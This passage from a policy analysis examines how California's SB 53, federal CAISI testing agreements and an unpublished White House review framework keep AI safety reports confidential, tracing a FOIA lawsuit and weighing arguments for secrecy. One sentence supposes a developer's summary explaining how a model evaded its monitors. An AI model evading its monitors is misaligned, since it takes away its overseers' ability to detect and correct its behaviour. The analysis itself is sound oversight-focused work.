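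SB 53 removes these steps. Once Cal OES establishes that a document is, for example, an internal-use summary, it can withhold all of it. It does not have to weigh the public interest or ask whether secrecy would conceal fraud, and a requester cannot demand the harmless paragraphs.

SB 53 differs most from the ordinary rules in its treatment of information that is unflattering but not technical. A developer would have had trouble protecting an admission that nobody had reviewed an assessment before staff began using the model, but SB 53 gives that admission the same protection as the design of a classifier.

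An exemption does not by itself forbid disclosure. SB 53 comes close to forbidding it for internal-use summaries, which developers submit "confidentially". Cal OES must let only personnel with a specific need to know see them, and must protect the files from unauthorised access. The law has no equivalent requirement for incident reports. If Cal OES wanted to publish one, a developer trying to stop it would have to rely mainly on trade-secret law, which would not cover a plain account of what went wrong.

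### Who else in government can see the reports

Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and covered-employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. Because sharing is discretionary, SB 53 does not entitle legislators to see a report or to learn that one exists.

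The sharing provision does not cover internal-use summaries. Cal OES might argue that an expert in another agency has a need to know, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise it not to send a summary to a legislative committee. The Legislature has subpoena powers, but its members would have to suspect that a summary contained something worth pursuing before using them.

A report that California shares with the federal government also loses some of its protection. Federal officials would have to answer a request for their copy under FOIA, and a state statute cannot satisfy Exemption 3. They would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another exemption and review the report passage by passage. A developer that wanted to keep an incident secret might therefore prefer that Cal OES not share the report.

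From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Neither annual report may include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. SB 53 does not exempt the annual reports from the Public Records Act, so the public should be able to get them, but with so few frontier developers it may be hard to make them both anonymous and informative.

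Neither annual report has to cover internal-use summaries. A legislator could therefore read every document SB 53 requires the state to produce and still not know how many summaries developers had submitted, or whether any described a serious risk.

California could also receive fewer incident reports than SB 53 appears to require. The law lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. Developers can then comply with the federal standards instead, even if those don't require them to report to California. If Cal OES used this power, incident information might go only to a federal agency, whose own rules would determine who could see it.

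### How the secrecy entered the bill

When the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysed Senator Scott Wiener's bill in April, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. It had no reporting system, so there were no reports to keep confidential. Wiener added the transparency rules in early July, after an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

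Legislators added the records exemption to SB 53 in two stages, according to the official summaries of each version collected in *SB 53* (2025), a page by the California news organisation CalMatters. The early July version had no exemption. Later that month, the bill gained one for incident reports, employee reports and summaries of safety audits. Amendments in September extended it to internal-use summaries.

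The July exemption was part of a package that mostly strengthened the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted independent audits from 2030 and a requirement that developers report the first time a model crossed one of their danger thresholds. The incident reports were then to go to the Attorney General, and the committee worried that no one else would have access to them and that other decision-makers could overlook serious risks. It responded by adding the power to share reports within government and the anonymised annual summary.

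In discussing incident reporting, the committee did not name any company or trade group that had asked for the exemption or explain why the Public Records Act's existing exemptions were inadequate. It seems to have assumed that the reports would be secret anyway and concentrated on letting a few more officials see them.

The reason for the September change is clearer. In July, the bill still required large developers to publish their assessments of internal use online, with redactions. By September, they had to send only summaries, and only to Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of critical safety incident to those that caused actual harm.

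The committee had to adapt its argument to the new rule. In July it had defended publication by arguing that the most serious risks might emerge well before release, and that disclosure would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare for them. In September it repeated the point about early risks to justify sending summaries to Cal OES, but dropped the part about experts and the public. If the most serious risks do emerge before release, the state has a good reason to want the information, but that does not explain why nobody else should have any of it.

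Industry groups had objected to publishing detail. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce compared the proposed disclosures to a bank putting the locations of its security cameras online. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that even describing the character of a redaction could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. The coalition's comparison is fair for cybersecurity practices, which it was discussing, but weaker for a finding that a model behaved dangerously in internal use, especially since the bill already let developers redact security details.

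Both the bill's supporters and its opponents cited the *California Report*. The trade groups quoted its advice that developers should disclose specific details about concrete vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who can fix them. But the same passage says that general details about risks can be public without undermining security. The report also describes how tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer, and recommends making AI developers' information on risks accessible to "policymakers and external experts". These passages support redacting a working attack, but not withholding every internal-use summary in full from everyone outside the government.

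### Did the concession work?

If legislators offered confidentiality to win acceptance of the bill, it had little visible effect on the lobbying in September. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, but these three discussed the new text in their joint letter.

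The groups thanked Wiener for other changes but objected to the confidential summaries too. They wrote that reporting every three months was unnecessary and that Cal OES would have to protect the information from criminals and foreign adversaries. They doubted that the state could keep it safe, so a promise of secrecy did not resolve their objections. They also argued that not requiring disclosure of any confidential or proprietary information would be better than making developers justify redactions.

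Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter, it mentioned the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements but did not present confidentiality as a condition of its support. It stressed that SB 53 would formalise practices leading developers already followed and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety and disclosure. So many provisions changed at once that the letters cannot show what the exemption contributed. The exemption may have mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's previous AI bill, than to the companies.

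The September amendments also complicate the idea that governments offer secrecy in exchange for information, because California widened the records exemption while requiring less information from developers. Developers no longer had to publish assessments of internal use, report the theft of weights when nobody was hurt, or report that a model had crossed a danger threshold for the first time. Legislators may have needed to make all of these concessions to pass any bill.

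The exemption received little attention by the end of the legislative process. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the Senate's vote on the Assembly's amendments, summarises the bill in nine points without mentioning the exemption. The official digest printed with the law describes the newly exempt assessments as covering risks from "internet use", evidently a mistake for "internal use".

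The floor analysis also estimates that the state's Department of Justice would need about $2 million a year and eight staff to review incident reports, publish summaries and enforce the law. But amendments had already given the job of receiving and reviewing incident reports to Cal OES, for which the analysis has no estimate. If only Cal OES can read a report, outsiders who might have spotted what officials miss can't help, so a great deal depends on whether Cal OES has staff who understand it.

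### The reason California gave

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to officials' writings. A statute that limits this right must include findings that identify the interest it protects and show why that interest needs protection. The constitution also requires courts to interpret such limits narrowly.

The California Legislature met this requirement in a single sentence, finding that publishing the three classes of report might reveal information that would endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident.

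In its constitutional finding, the Legislature justified the exemption on safety grounds alone and did not mention trade secrets. Wiener had presented the separate redaction rule as a way to protect those, telling a committee that developers would "be able to redact those to protect trade secrets", according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. The finding therefore does not support defending the exemption as protection for intellectual property.

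Safety is a good reason to withhold some incident reports. An early report might describe an attack that still works, and publishing it could help others repeat the attack before the developer fixes the problem. This reason becomes weaker over time, but the exemption has no end date, so Cal OES could withhold a ten-year-old report about a model the developer has since retired.

The finding is harder to apply to internal-use summaries. They are routine documents, and in most quarters there may be no incident response that publication could compromise. A summary that explained how a model had evaded its monitors could still endanger the public, but that would justify redacting the explanation rather than withholding the whole summary. The July version of the finding gave the same reason for withholding incident reports, employee reports and audit summaries. Legislators later dropped the audits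 and made the internal-use summaries confidential without changing the reason.

### Other ways to divide the information

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to make redacted records available to both the public and the Attorney General. The public would have known that a document existed and roughly what was missing from it. The Attorney General could have requested the full version, compared the two, and judged whether the developer had redacted too much. SB 53 gives the public no version of an internal-use summary, and nobody outside Cal OES can easily judge whether the secrecy is necessary.

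The July version of SB 53 would have kept audits more confidential than SB 1047 would have. The developer would have kept the auditor's report, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days. That summary would have been exempt from the Public Records Act, though the Attorney General would have included anonymised and aggregated information from the audits in an annual report. The final law dropped the audits, so Cal OES has no regular independent check on the summaries it receives from developers. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban can be enforced only if someone notices them.

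New York's legislature took a different approach in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version would have let developers keep secrets from the public without letting them decide what state officials could read. Developers would have published a redacted safety protocol, but the state's attorney general and its homeland security division could have asked for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and would have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2025 text is more useful as an example of an alternative design than as a guide to current law.

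Legislators can also leave the evidence with private organisations. SB 813, which California Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that private organisations certify AI developers' safety measures. AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, concerned regulating AI auditors. California's Public Records Act covers records that a public agency prepares, owns, uses or keeps. It would not normally cover a private auditor's files, so an audit that no official received could stay secret without an exemption.

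## Federal testing agreements and the unpublished review framework

California's rules on what it keeps secret are in a public statute. The federal rules for testing AI models before release are in CAISI's agreements with individual developers and in a framework drawn up under Executive Order 14409. The government has refused to release the framework and does not seem to have published the agreements, so most of what outsiders know comes from announcements, leaks to the press and a FOIA lawsuit.

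### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The institute described each as a memorandum of understanding that would give it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so the 2024 descriptions are not a reliable guide to OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms.

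The agreements govern sensitive work, including tests of models without their safeguards. NIST's announcement omits the text of the new agreements and their legal form. The legal form affects how much protection a developer gets. A memorandum of understanding often just records what the parties intend to do, and a court might not enforce it. An ordinary contract could give a developer a claim for damages if officials leaked its files. A cooperative research agreement could also protect CAISI's own test results. The announcement also doesn't specify whether developers can review CAISI's findings before publication, or what happens to a model without safeguards once testing ends.

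Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes, gives feedback. Any agency that keeps a copy of a developer's file may have to answer a FOIA request for it, so a confidentiality promise that bound only CAISI would not cover other agencies' copies. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. If officials classify the results, FOIA's Exemption 1, which covers properly classified national security information, can protect them regardless of what the developer negotiated.

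The May announcement soon disappeared. On 11 May, Reuters found that the link led to an error page (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, carried by CNA). The link later redirected to CAISI's website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately comment. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement. The text is back on NIST's website, and deleting it hid little because the press had already covered the agreements. But if the Journal's sources are right, CAISI could not decide for itself whether to tell the public about the agreements.

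### Why CAISI stopped publishing

The Journal's article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also reported a broader restriction. People familiar with the matter said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI continued to test models and share its work inside the government.

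The restriction has outlasted the reason the Journal's sources gave for its timing. The White House finished its framework at the end of July, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

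Promises to developers do not explain this silence very well. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published results from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model soon after each came out, so its agreements with those companies evidently allowed some publication. CAISI also published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted these evaluations in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and CAISI had presumably promised the company nothing. Withholding reports like these doesn't protect an American developer's trade secrets.

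There is also little sign that developers wanted the halt. The Journal reported that OpenAI and other companies had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and that some officials thought Cairncross and his allies were using the halt to gain more control over testing. These accounts come from anonymous sources who may have taken sides in the dispute. But an agency can stop publishing for political or national security reasons without a developer asking it to, and a weaker confidentiality guarantee would not make it publish again.

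### What the executive order promises developers

Executive Order 14409 gave several departments 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for developers. The process, under Section 3(a), is meant to measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The framework, under Section 3(b), would let developers ask whether a model under development meets the threshold, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that get early access.

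The White House included the confidentiality guarantee in section 3(b)(ii), which makes government access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Access can last up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners.

This clause alone gives developers very little protection because it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to the framework. The order limits officials' early access to 30 days but sets no period for keeping the results secret and no deadline for deleting files. Section 5 also rules out any right that a developer could enforce in court and requires agencies to follow existing law, including FOIA.

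The benchmarking process is the only thing the order requires officials to classify. It does not mention classifying the framework, the terms of access or the names of trusted partners. Officials could still classify some of that information under the general rules on national security secrets, but they would have to justify doing so.

Section 3(c) prevents officials from treating the order as authority for a mandatory licensing or preclearance system. It does not restrict their powers under other laws, and the government used one of those powers almost immediately. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the FOIA suit, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic had to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The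 bureau later allowed a group of trusted partners, which it did not name, to access Mythos 5, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners.

A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that joining the review may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Developers did get a shorter review than the 90 days the government had earlier considered. But if they join mainly because they fear what officials could do to their next release, confidentiality explains less of their decision than the voluntary design implies.

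### What outsiders know about the framework

The White House briefed companies on the framework in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those reviewing it. Some of the framework's details soon reached the press.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework applies to closed-source models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so its description is looser than the order's, which ties the designation to a measured threshold for cyber capabilities. The framework may refer to that threshold in a passage the sources did not describe.

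Protect Democracy's brief, drawing on the same reporting, describes several more operational rules. During a 30-day government review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict its own employees from using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. The limit on employees could slow research at a lab that uses its newest model for that work, and a smaller developer would want to know about it before deciding whether to take part.

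The rules may also change. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, which were excluded at the time. The article gives two defences of the secrecy, that it protected national security and that the document was still evolving. An unfinished document is easier to withhold under FOIA, so it matters whether officials were describing a draft or a finished policy that they might later amend.

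### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a good-government nonprofit, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), Cairncross's office in the White House; the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; the Bureau of Industry and Security; and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) requests the framework's full text, records of the companies involved or considered, and the legal authority for the review. It also requests similar records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, including the terms on which companies take part. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request for the framework.

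Protect Democracy also asked for expedited processing, which FOIA allows when a group that mainly disseminates information shows an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. Agencies have ten days to decide whether to grant it. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to expedite and appealed two days later. The science office told Protect Democracy to deliver the request another way, and the other two agencies did not acknowledge the request in time.

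ONCD had little experience with such requests. In March, it had proposed its first FOIA regulations, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), which committed it to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public".

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It asked for a preliminary injunction requiring them to finish their searches by 15 September and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. The cybersecurity information-sharing law on which GOLD EAGLE relies was then due to expire also on 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because Congress had to decide whether to renew the law and new models were already going through the review.

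Judges seldom grant preliminary injunctions in FOIA cases, as Protect Democracy acknowledged. They have sometimes done so when the public needed records before a fixed date, such as the end of the 2020 census. In this case, the two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint status report filed on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
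- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners under the framework
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

It had dropped its broader request for records of every company that had joined or been considered for either programme, so even a complete victory might not give the public a full list of participants.

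### The 30 withheld records

ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Narrowing a request can speed up the answer, but it does not normally oblige the agency to release anything. ONCD's answer was quick compared with another case reported by CBS News, in which the Justice Department told a different nonprofit to expect a 620-day wait for one legal memo.

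Protect Democracy posted ONCD's letter along with a Vaughn index. The most detailed account of both is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small site that covers AI incidents and lawsuits. It groups the records as follows:

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
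| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 records, made up of emails and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials sent the earliest of the 28 messages five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was approving trusted partners before it had finished the rules for choosing them. This fits the June reports about OpenAI and Anthropic. The latest message shows that officials were still approving partners in mid-September, after Protect Democracy had sued. The number of messages does not show how many models or partners were involved, since one email could name several partners and several emails could concern one model.

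The government offered the draft order, which officials wrote nine days before Trump signed the final version, as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. If the search was thorough, the agencies may have had no separate final document explaining their authority to run the review. They might have thought a voluntary programme did not need one. In that case, the public has only the signed order, which cites no specific statute for the framework.

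Nothing in the index matches the request for GOLD EAGLE's terms. The agencies may not have given companies any such terms in writing, or the search may have missed them. Protect Democracy can ask the court to examine whether the agencies looked in the right places, which is a separate question from whether an exemption applies.

### Did the government classify the framework in time?

Exemption 1 is probably the government's strongest claim, because judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about national security. ONCD asserted that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". To use the exemption, an agency has to show that officials followed both the criteria and the procedures of the governing executive order when they classified the record.

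In early August, Axios reported that the White House had finished the framework but did not plan to publish it. An unnamed official explained that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". The framework is dated 31 July, so a final version apparently existed by then. The official did not directly call the whole document unclassified, but this would be an odd reason to give for keeping a classified document private.

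The remark may have been careless, or it may have applied only to part of the framework. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has also argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information. If the framework includes a threshold from the classified benchmark, for example, that would justify withholding the threshold, but the government would still have to explain why it could not release the rest.

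Officials may also have classified the framework after August. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, on certain conditions:

1. The government must not already have released the information to the public under proper authority.
2. The information must meet the ordinary criteria for classification, including a risk of identifiable damage to national security.
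3. Officials must consider each document individually.
4. The agency's head, its deputy head or the senior official in charge of classification must take part personally or direct the decision.

Showing the framework to selected companies probably does not count as releasing it to the public, so classifying it late would not be unlawful in itself. But the government would need to show who made the decision, when and why. The same order forbids classifying information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

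If instead the framework was already classified when company representatives reviewed it on 4 August, they would ordinarily have needed security clearances and a need to know. This is possible, since some employees of large AI companies have clearances. An attendance list and the markings on the document could settle the matter. Protect Democracy can ask for a sworn explanation. The judge can also read the seven pages privately, which would take less time than resolving most disputes about a Vaughn index. Even if officials made a procedural mistake, the judge would not necessarily order release, because courts have sometimes let agencies correct such mistakes.

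The same questions arise for the 28 messages to AI labs. Officials cannot lawfully send classified information to uncleared staff or through ordinary email. The government might reply that each message was harmless alone but that together they would give a foreign intelligence service a list of organisations with early access to powerful hacking tools. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a compilation when it reveals something the individual items do not. That argument is stronger for the partners' names than for the criteria officials used to choose them.

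### The other exemptions

Protect Democracy can get a passage released only if it defeats every exemption claimed for that passage. Even if the judge rejects the classification claim for the framework, the group must still overcome Exemptions 3 and 5.

The Exemption 3 claim relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is poorly suited to a document the government wrote about its own procedures. The Act might protect a passage describing a vulnerability a company had reported, but a rule about how long officials can test a model does not describe a threat. The government also cites the Act for the messages about trusted partners, although an organisation's name is not normally a threat indicator either.

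Exemption 4 fits those messages better. The government says it derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. A customer list is ordinary commercial information, and a rival could use it to approach the same buyers. Protect Democracy could answer that officials approved these partners, and that the public has an interest in the government's decisions even when a company suggested the names. But if Exemption 4 applies, FOIA does not let a judge order release on that ground alone. The judge could still require the government to release parts of the messages that would not identify a customer, such as standard conditions of access.

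Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government. ONCD claimed privileges for officials' deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. The draft executive order seems to fit the first two, since it records discussions lawyers had before the president made a decision.

The deliberative privilege is less suited to the framework. It protects the discussion before a decision, and the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that agencies cannot use it to hide final decisions they treat as working law. Protect Democracy argues that the framework is final. The government could reply that Forlini described the companies as reviewing a "current draft" on 4 August. But if officials have been applying the version dated 31 July, calling it a draft should not help the government much.

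The presidential communications privilege could be more useful to the government because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. Courts have treated it as harder to overcome than the other two, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In another recent FOIA case, about a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the government's claims of deliberative process and attorney-client privilege but was still considering the presidential communications claim in November.

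Hammond had told the Daily Signal in August that ONCD and the agencies implementing the order "do not have executive privilege". This is too sweeping, because an agency can invoke the president's privilege for some communications with him and his close advisers. But a decision from the same court, *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), helps Protect Democracy. The judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had distributed well beyond the president's close advisers, and objected to treating a policy that agencies were carrying out as a confidential communication. The White House showed its AI framework to companies as well as agencies. However, the decision does not bind other judges, and the foreign aid directive was unclassified.

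As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims. A judge could rule differently on each of the three groups of records, perhaps ordering the release of most of the framework while letting the government withhold the partners' names and the lawyers' discussion.

### Who receives auditors' findings under the White House Accord?

On 29 September, while the agencies were still processing Protect Democracy's request, Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported at the time, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according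 to the Associated Press. It is therefore unclear whether any government office will receive the auditors' findings.

FOIA will not apply to a report that goes only to a company's board. If CAISI receives a copy, a journalist can request it.

A report sent to the White House is harder to classify in this way. FOIA applies to some White House offices, including ONCD, which accepted that it had to answer Protect Democracy's request. The Supreme Court explained in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980) that FOIA does not apply to the president's immediate personal staff or to units whose only job is to advise and assist him. Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. If the auditors' reports go there, a requester may first have to establish whether the force is itself an agency, or whether Clayton's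 intelligence office, which is one, controls its files.

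## The case for promising confidentiality

The White House did not respond when asked why it was keeping the framework private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Developers, their trade groups and some legislators have made five main arguments for why a government should keep what it learns confidential, about access, frankness, attackers, rivals and lawsuits. Few of them want everything kept secret. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, want federal law to require developers to publish safety reports.

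### Offering something for access

Executive Order 14409 leaves federal officials unable to compel a developer to hand over a model, so they have to offer incentives. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* says the review relies on "participation incentives rather than statutory enforcement authority". The administration chose this approach. Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September 2026 that he wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime", as MeriTalk's *Cairncross* reports.

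Lawyers are already advising developers to bargain for confidentiality. In *New AI Executive Order*, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) told them to "insist on appropriate assurance" that the government would protect their information, legally and technically, before they made any models available. WilmerHale expected negotiations over trade secrets, model weights, and whether the information would go to operators of critical infrastructure as well as to federal agencies.

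Developers also gain from government testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told the White House that the government has expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological and nuclear threats that nobody else has. For example, a lab that hires its own biologists still can't get classified reports on the problems holding back a hostile state's weapons programme.

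Confidentiality, within the limits of FOIA, is one of the few things CAISI can offer labs in return for access. OpenAI's *AI in America* proposed a different benefit, which was to exempt companies working with the government on testing from some state regulation. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, called this "part of the incentive" for voluntary review in an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). But CAISI cannot set aside state laws on its own.

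### A small model of the decision

Suppose a developer shares something when the benefit exceeds the chance of disclosure times the loss that disclosure would cause. The numbers below are invented.

Harrow, the imaginary developer from the earlier examples, is considering whether to give CAISI three things. It expects to get advice worth $2 million from sharing each one. Without an exemption, it sees a 10% chance that the material will get out, made up of 8% through a records request and 2% through a leak or theft. An exemption removes only the risk from records requests.

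| What Harrow could share | Loss if it gets out | Expected loss without exemption (10%) | Expected loss with exemption (2%) | Harrow's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | $10 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | Shares either way |
| Classifier design | $40 million | $4 million | $0.8 million | Shares only with an exemption |
| Model weights | $150 million | $15 million | $3 million | Refuses either way |

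The exemption changes only Harrow's decision about sharing the classifier. Harrow would share the scores anyway, so exempting them only reduces what the public gets. Even with the exemption, Harrow would refuse to share the weights until the chance of a leak or theft fell below about 1.3%, so the government would need better security.

Refusing can also hurt a developer. Cooper and colleagues warn that a developer that declines testing could face criticism if its model later harms national security. If Harrow expects refusal to cost it $3 million for each item, it will share anything with an expected loss below $5 million. It will then hand over the classifier design even without an exemption, so the exemption affects only whether it shares the weights.

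Real developers can't estimate these odds precisely, and a cautious one might refuse to share information even when sharing is worth the risk. Defenders of exemptions can fairly say that a clear statute helps by reducing both the risk and the developer's uncertainty about it.

### Getting a frank account

An engineer writing for a few specialists can admit that she found a problem by chance and doesn't know how long it had existed. If she expects a journalist to read the report, she or the lawyer who edits it will probably stick to what the company can prove.

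The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes a similar argument about organisations, warning that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It argues that organisations will "rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This matters most for near misses and early warnings, which are often too minor for an incident-reporting law to cover but can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

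In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, on the condition that recipients use it only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, though it doesn't describe any of them. These companies were sharing with each other, and a government might not get the same frankness on the same terms because it can fine companies for what they admit.

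### Keeping information from attackers

Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it as well as the people who could fix it. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told California legislators that publishing safety protocols under SB 53 risked "creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". The Chamber of Progress also warned that attackers could exploit "disclosed model weaknesses or mitigation gaps", according to the Senate floor analysis of the bill. A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, applied the point to the federal review, arguing that early knowledge of what models can do in cyberattacks could be strategically valuable and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

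The argument for confidentiality is very strong for an attack that still works, or for a description of a filter detailed enough to help someone evade the filter. It is weaker for the safety protocols that worried the Business Software Alliance, since developers could redact them.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. This is probably the best version of the argument for confidentiality, because it shows how secrecy can give an overseer more information. An agency that had to publish everything it received could safely ask only for the general description.

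### Keeping information from rivals

A foreign competitor could read anything an agency released under FOIA. Cooper and colleagues list both public disclosure requests and espionage as ways a developer could lose control of its models. The executive order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

Sixteen companies took a similar position in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises quoted in Belfield's (2025) *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*. They promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the commitments, they should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including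 their home governments. On this wording, before a developer withholds commercially sensitive information from the public, it has to consider how much the public would gain from knowing it.

If a lab reports a better way to catch misuse and its competitors copy it, the lab loses an advantage but the public is safer. The Forum's members share information about vulnerabilities with one another for much the same reason. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify for training methods and research plans than for defences that every developer needs.

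Some developers may want protection from officials as well as from competitors. The Business Software Alliance complained in August 2025 that SB 53 did not protect trade secrets in the audit summaries that would go to the Attorney General, although the bill had gained a public-records exemption for those summaries in July. The group either overlooked the exemption or wanted more protection than it could give.

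### Keeping reports out of court

A person who sues a developer for negligence usually has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. A report in which the developer's staff warned of that harm months earlier would be excellent evidence. The Chamber of Progress objected that publishing detailed reports raised "legal and reputational risks associated with even speculative harms".

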